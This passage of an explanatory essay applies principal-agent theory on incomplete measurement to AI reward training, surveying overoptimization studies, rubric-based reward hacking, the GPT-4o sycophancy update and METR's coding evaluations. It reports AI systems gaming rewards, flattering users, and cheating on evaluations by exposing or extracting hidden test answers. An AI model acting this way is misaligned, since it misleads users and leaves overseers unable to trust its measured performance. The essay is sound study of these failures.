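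Wang and Huang's most distinctive argument is that evaluation covers a smaller share of a system's qualities as the system gains tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that work together. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 in the first case, but only 500 of the 5,050 in the second.

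This is a good reason to expect evaluation to fall behind, though the developer can't learn how many qualities are critical by counting them. She may also be able to check the final result, which would catch mistakes from many pairs at once. Wang and Huang reply that one overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator. But one score can reward every quality if it has the right weights. The more serious problem is that she probably doesn't know them for thousands of interactions.

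They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable system would spend part of its budget on making its work harder to evaluate. Making the system more capable could then leave the principal worse off. Such a system would violate Austin's premise that the agent can't fake the measures, just as the interviewers violated it when they tore up their slips.

### Training held close to a starting model

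Developers often limit how far reward training can change a language model. They reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the difference between the trained model's answers and the starting model's. They usually measure this difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, in units called nats. KL is zero if the trained model gives every answer with the same probability as the starting model.

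If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the optimal trained model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by *e*^(reward/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Such training mostly makes some of the starting model's existing answers more common. Whatever tends to accompany the rewarded quality in those answers becomes more common too.

Suppose *x* is the brevity of an answer and *y* is its thoroughness. Across the starting model's answers, both are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is −0.6 because short answers tend to leave things out. The value to the user is *x* + 2*y*, but the developer rewards only *x*.

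With these assumptions, the average of *x* rises by 1/*β*, the average of *y* changes by the correlation times 1/*β*, and the KL divergence is 1/(2*β*²). If *β* is 0.5, the KL divergence is 2 nats. Brevity rises by 2 and thoroughness falls by 1.2, so the value to the user changes by 2 − 2.4 = −0.4.

In the table, the correlation varies while the KL stays at 2 nats. The last column shows what the developer could have gained by rewarding the true value.

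| Correlation | Change in *x* | Change in *y* | Change in value | Change in value if the reward is *x* + 2*y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +2 | −1.2 | −0.4 | +3.2 |
| −0.5 | +2 | −1.0 | 0 | +3.5 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| +0.6 | +2 | +1.2 | +4.4 | +5.4 |

So the same incomplete reward can do harm or a great deal of good. If *x* were a correct final answer and *y* were sound reasoning, the correlation would probably be positive, and rewarding *x* alone would capture most of the possible gain. Wang and Huang also note that neglected qualities can "free-ride" on effort put into related ones.

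Tightening the limit to 0.5 nats reduces the loss of value from 0.4 to 0.2, but the reward still does harm. Austin's choice path had an early stretch where the reward helped. This case has none because the starting model, unlike his agent, doesn't begin at the best mix. From the first step, the user loses more from reduced thoroughness than they gain from added brevity.

Gibbons warned against choosing a measure by its past correlation with success. In this example, the past correlation is a perfect guide because the calculation assumes that it stays the same however far training goes. This assumption is most plausible when the trained model stays close to the starting one. With a weaker penalty, the model may give answers that the starting model almost never gave, and the old correlation might not hold for them. Manheim illustrates this with height, which correlates with skill at basketball,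 although the tallest people in the world are unlikely to be the best players.

### Whether a starting model has internal motivation

A stronger penalty *β*, like stronger internal motivation, reduces the distortion that a given reward causes.

But internal motivation also directs Austin's agent toward what the customer wants, while the penalty pulls the trained model back toward whatever the starting model did, good or bad. If the starting model learned from text full of confident mistakes, the penalty helps preserve them. So the claim that an unsupervised agent divides its effort well doesn't automatically apply to the trained model, and without that claim there is less reason to expect partial supervision to be worse than none. Wang and Huang avoid this problem only by assuming that the agent's behavior that isn't driven by evaluation serves the principal's true goal.

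Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who each earn a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase later appears in the way. The robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. The person walks around it, although her contract doesn't cover vases either. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, so she reads an unwritten term into the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need a similar way for the system to consult human norms outside its reward.

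Language models have learned from human writing and could presumably explain why one shouldn't break a vase. This makes Austin's assumption that the agent knows the best mix more plausible for them than for the robot. He also assumes that the agent wants to act on that knowledge, which is harder to establish. Part of the person's restraint comes from an external incentive, the fear of being fired, which has no obvious equivalent for a language model.

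In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology), Gasser et al. (2026) point out that people often stubbornly ignore even obvious ways to do better on a measure, and claim that an AI model won't. If they are right, inertia helps protect unmeasured work in human workplaces. A model may also have some inertia at the start of training, since training can't reward a trick the model never tries, but long enough training will probably reduce it.

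### What the system has to divide

Austin's argument also requires the agent's effort to be limited, so that more effort on one task means less on another. A language model doesn't tire, and a developer can often train it to do better arithmetic without making its grammar worse.

Some limits do exist. An answer has a limited length, and a system can use only so much computation on it, which is the budget in Wang and Huang's model. A coding system that uses its whole budget to pass the visible tests has none left to check other cases. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the scarce resource is the users' attention, which would limit the company however powerful its system became.

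Other conflicts have nothing to do with effort. If a user is wrong, a chatbot can't both agree with him and correct him, even with unlimited computation. Rewarding agreement in such cases directly reduces honesty. The multitask formulas can describe this as very strong competition between tasks, but Austin's picture of an agent running out of hours doesn't explain it.

A developer therefore can't assume that every quality the reward leaves out will suffer. She has to ask what the rewarded quality would displace in the answers her system can give. If it displaces nothing critical, partial supervision may be an improvement with little downside, as it was for the network whose users had spare attention.

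### Training changes the agent

A bonus gives an employee a reason to behave differently. If the firm abolishes it, he can go back to his old way of working, unless the bonus has weakened his internal motivation. Reward training, by contrast, changes the model itself, so the model keeps the habits it acquired in training when people later use it, even though usually nobody is still scoring its answers for reward.

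Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, so the system's work can become distorted even if the system doesn't understand the measure or want a high score. Austin's employee, by contrast, looks at the bonus and decides to neglect the referrals.

Crowding out may therefore be a more serious risk for AI systems than for people. Training could directly replace a useful habit with one that scores better. It could equally strengthen useful habits, if the developer knew how to reward them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents arrive with their own goals, while the designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the designer and the system can share it. An employer who wanted to manage by trust would benefit from being able to set workers' goals this way. But the designer can only set the goal through a reward or some other kind of training, which may also be incomplete.

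A developer training an AI system doesn't have to pay it for working harder or for bearing the risk of an unlucky score, so two of the costs in the economists' models disappear. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for teachers' pay, the term for risk would drop out. Distortion would then be the main reason to keep a reward weak.

A developer can also measure a model without motivating it, which Austin thought nearly impossible with people. The model can't adjust its work to a check if the results never enter its training and it can't tell when it is being checked. Manheim recommends using measures as feedback instead of tying rewards to them, and for a developer this could mean keeping some checks out of the reward. This separation is easy to lose, because a developer who trains twenty versions and releases the one that does best on a check kept out of the reward has begun to select for that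 check too.

If the reward was a mistake, the developer can go back to the copy of the model she saved before training, which a manager can't do with staff.

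## What happens when AI systems are trained on incomplete rewards

Researchers can test some of Austin's ideas more easily on AI systems than on employees, because they can save every version of a system and have a better judge regrade its answers. They have often found that the reward keeps rising while the work gets worse.

Austin's model explains a training failure only if the reward leaves out something that matters. Suppose a grader checks only whether medical answers name the right drug. The correct dose is then an omitted dimension. But if the grader gives credit for a drug that the answer never names, it is mismeasuring a dimension that the developer did include.

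### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

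They optimized in two ways. One was ordinary reward training. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both ways, the gold score first rose and then fell as the optimized model moved away from the starting model. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the change in the gold score was close to

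- *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-n
- *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reward training.

*α* mainly reflects the early gain and *β* the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The formulas imply a break-even point like the one on Austin's choice path, beyond which the customer would have been better off with the starting model. For best-of-n, the break-even divergence is four times the divergence at which the gold score peaks, and for reward training it is about 7.4 times. Larger proxies and more data reduced the harm.

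Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then favors lucky answers as well as good ones, so on average the gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it doesn't fall.

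Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs mainly because the system starts giving answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better among the proxy's examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The error would then be in how the proxy scores a quality it already measures. They also note a resemblance to the theorem on omitted attributes, since a proxy may leave out features that matter. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition, so it can't show what happens when human raters overlook something they care about.

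More training data helps only a little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a newer gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, 500 times as much data raises the possible gain by only about 40 percent. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

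The early rise isn't guaranteed either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes cases where quality improves steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on how the reward's faults relate to the behavior that training encourages, as in the earlier example of brevity and thoroughness. A proxy that scored every answer one point too high would do no harm, because it would still rank the answers correctly.

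*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points after training. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four. Its answers also used more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. The reward had almost no correlation with correctness during training, so correctness was in effect an unmeasured critical dimension, and the result fits Austin's model well.

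### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, and it also agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

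A small change in how the reward weights its signals can determine whether training encourages flattery. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 point on the primary signal and raises it by 2 points on user feedback. If user feedback makes up 30 percent of the reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, flattery changes the total reward by 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so training discourages it. At 40 percent, the change is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

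So the reward did include a signal that discouraged sycophancy, but that signal had lost too much of its influence, which is the fault in Baker's lopsided measures. The new signal also contained an error, because it sometimes rewarded pleasing users without helping them. OpenAI added a measure and got a worse result, which can't happen in Austin's model if the measures are accurate and the principal pays for the best mix.

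The case also complicates Austin's idea that the customer is the sole judge of the work. The customers rated the answers themselves, but someone may enjoy an answer today and be worse off next month for having followed it. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

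The checks before release had a clearer omission, which was that none of them tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its usual tests looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. This is much like Austin's inference problem, since the favorable figures covered only what the company had thought to measure. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns, even when the figures look good.

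OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the feedback signal.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests are a convenient reward for coding systems because they run quickly and need no human reviewer. They can check whether a program gives the right results, but they can't easily check whether its documentation is clear.

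METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38 percent of attempts, the code passed tests written by the projects' developers, which the agent hadn't seen. METR reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still got its main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, while the developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do a whole task.

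Most of these faults were in omitted dimensions, but four attempts are far too few to measure how common each fault is. Attempts that failed the tests had similar problems with documentation and formatting. The agent may simply have been bad at both, or unaware of how much they mattered in these projects.

In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They also reviewed some human-written changes that their projects had once accepted, and approved only 68 percent, so METR adjusted the AI systems' results to this human baseline.

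Even after the adjustment, the systems scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Sometimes they objected to the quality of the code, which the tests did not score. In other cases, the change failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Those failures are errors in a scored dimension, because the tests were supposed to catch them.

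Neither study shows that training on tests made systems neglect everything else. METR compared two ways of judging the same work. To test for distortion, it would have needed to compare similar systems trained with and without the tests as a reward.

Some of the follow-up's results count against the idea that AI systems simply neglect whatever isn't rewarded. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, which the benchmark doesn't reward. Maintainers' approval seemed to rise more slowly than test scores across the five models, but METR considers that evidence weak. It also notes that the systems had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

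### When the result depends on cheating

Gao and colleagues studied systems that weren't capable enough to manipulate their reward deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

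The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not a reliable measurement |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks.

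Like the employment staff who tore up interview slips, the AI model faked a measured result instead of neglecting unmeasured work. Austin's model could cover this case if obeying the rules counted as an unmeasured dimension of the work. But every faked result breaks some unscored rule, so that definition would erase the distinction between neglect and faking.

METR was testing a finished model, so its results don't show which part of the model's training led to the cheating. It adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

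### Scoring more of each answer

Developers have moved toward full supervision with *rubrics*, which are checklists for individual questions. A medical rubric might have items for naming the likely cause, advising the patient to see a doctor, and listing three warning signs. A language model judges whether the answer satisfies each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. They trained one small language model on medical questions and another on science questions, once with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger and substantially more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the answers against the same rubrics. If all three rejected an item that the training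 judge had credited, Mahmoud and colleagues counted that credit as an error. The three models also compared answers without seeing the rubric, which could reveal losses on qualities the rubric left out.

The weaker judge made more errors as training went on. At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items for which the judge had newly given an answer credit. In medicine, the share of these that the three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The weaker judge had often given full credit for part of what an item required, or accepted an answer that was only on the right topic.

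On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weaker judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316. The weaker judge's errors therefore prevented part of the possible gain, but the model trained with it still ended well above where it started.

For the medical model with the stronger judge, the three reference models preferred the trained version on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

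| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent went to avoiding faults, including false statements. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it might go wrong. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, more of which were incorrect.

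Of these results, this one comes closest to Austin's stronger claim. The model did better on what the reward measured, but the judges thought its answers were worse overall than before any reward training. The rubrics did give correctness a little weight, so part of the problem was lopsided weights rather than complete omission.

Comparing the results of training with each judge gives a rough idea of how much harm each kind of fault did. With the weaker judge, overall quality, assessed without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the stronger judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31, so better judging removed more than half of the loss in medicine and about four fifths in science. Omissions and poor weights probably explain much of the rest, though the stronger judge still made some errors.

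These results depend on the reference models' grading criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed them to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That seems reasonable for medical advice, but it may have increased the preference for the untrained model. Patients didn't judge the answers, and each version comes from only one training run.

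A judge's errors can cause reward hacking even when the rubric omits nothing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases and reliably made training go wrong. A longer rubric would offer little protection against such biases.

### Changing the rubric or the reward models

When a rubric is fixed, a model can learn a trick that is rewarded every time. For example, if an item asks for a well-organized answer, the model can learn to begin every answer with a neat summary, whatever comes after it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training, then checked the results on separate benchmarks with a stronger judge. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for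 a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the items removed | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

With the whole rubric, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. Removing rubric items reduced the later decline but didn't prevent it. But for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, removing half the items left the late medical average unchanged.

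Randomly removing rubric items resembles hiding from an employee which task will count. In Ederer and colleagues' model, though, the agent balances his work because he dislikes risk. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing items instead works by making the reward less dependable for answers that rely on a single item, though they don't regard this explanation as established. Random removal also can't create a reward for something that was never in the rubric.

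Developers can add rubric items that penalize known faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in rubrics before training. Either approach could correct omissions, but only those that a person or another model has detected.

Another option is to combine several reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which this reduced overoptimization. One of the papers they cite, published by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, also found that it did not eliminate reward hacking. Combining models can correct mistakes that each makes independently, but all of them will probably miss whatever their raters couldn't see. The developer also has to pay to train and run the extra models.

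She can instead collect fresh human judgments of the trained system's answers and update the reward model. This helps with answers unlike those the old reward model learned from. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of training into *k* rounds improves the result in proportion to log *k*. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports research in which repeated updates slowed overoptimization but brought diminishing gains.

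Correcting one known fault may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model and finds a similar curve. Correcting for the length of answers didn't relieve the problem and may have made it worse.

### Stopping early and staying close

The other way to avoid dysfunction in Austin's model is to keep the reward weak. In AI training, a developer can do this by stopping early or using a KL penalty.

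Early stopping would have worked well in Yang and colleagues' experiments. With the whole rubric, stopping at the peak would have given a medical score 3 percentage points above the late average and a science score about 17 points above it. Removing half the rubric items raised the late averages by only 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But the training judge's score was still rising at the peak, so a developer watching it would have seen no reason to stop. The developer needs a better source of information, such as the stronger judge. It costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is too expensive for grading every answer but affordable for a check every 20 steps.

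Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require another judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely those answers were with and without it. As useful training proceeds, the model depends less on the rubric and the difference shrinks. Once the difference stopped shrinking, the reference models' rubric scores had usually stopped improving too. The signal and the scores always peaked within 100 training steps of each other.

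This signal can help with a judge's errors, but it can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the signal kept improving almost to the end, yet the reference models rated the untrained version higher once they no longer had the rubric.

The KL penalty may add little to early stopping. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably raise the gold score. A developer watching the proxy score would have overestimated how much the penalty helped. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result.

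The right distance also depends on the quality of the reward. Aouad and colleagues calculate that, in theory, the distance a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. With ten times as much data, the developer could allow only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Their experiments used another model's preferences to select or reweight answers from a fixed model, so this advice still needs testing with human raters and ordinary reward training.

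A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety. In *Better Call Reward*, the number of correct answers on a set of 84 examples fell from 42 to 28 between training steps 15 and 45, although the recorded KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. Training software often averages this figure over the short pieces of text that make up an answer, so the divergence for a whole answer may have been much larger. Still, accuracy was already falling at the earliest checks, less than a tenth of the way through training. A KL penalty or an early stop could have limited the damage, but if accuracy fell from the first step, the model would have been most accurate with no training at all.
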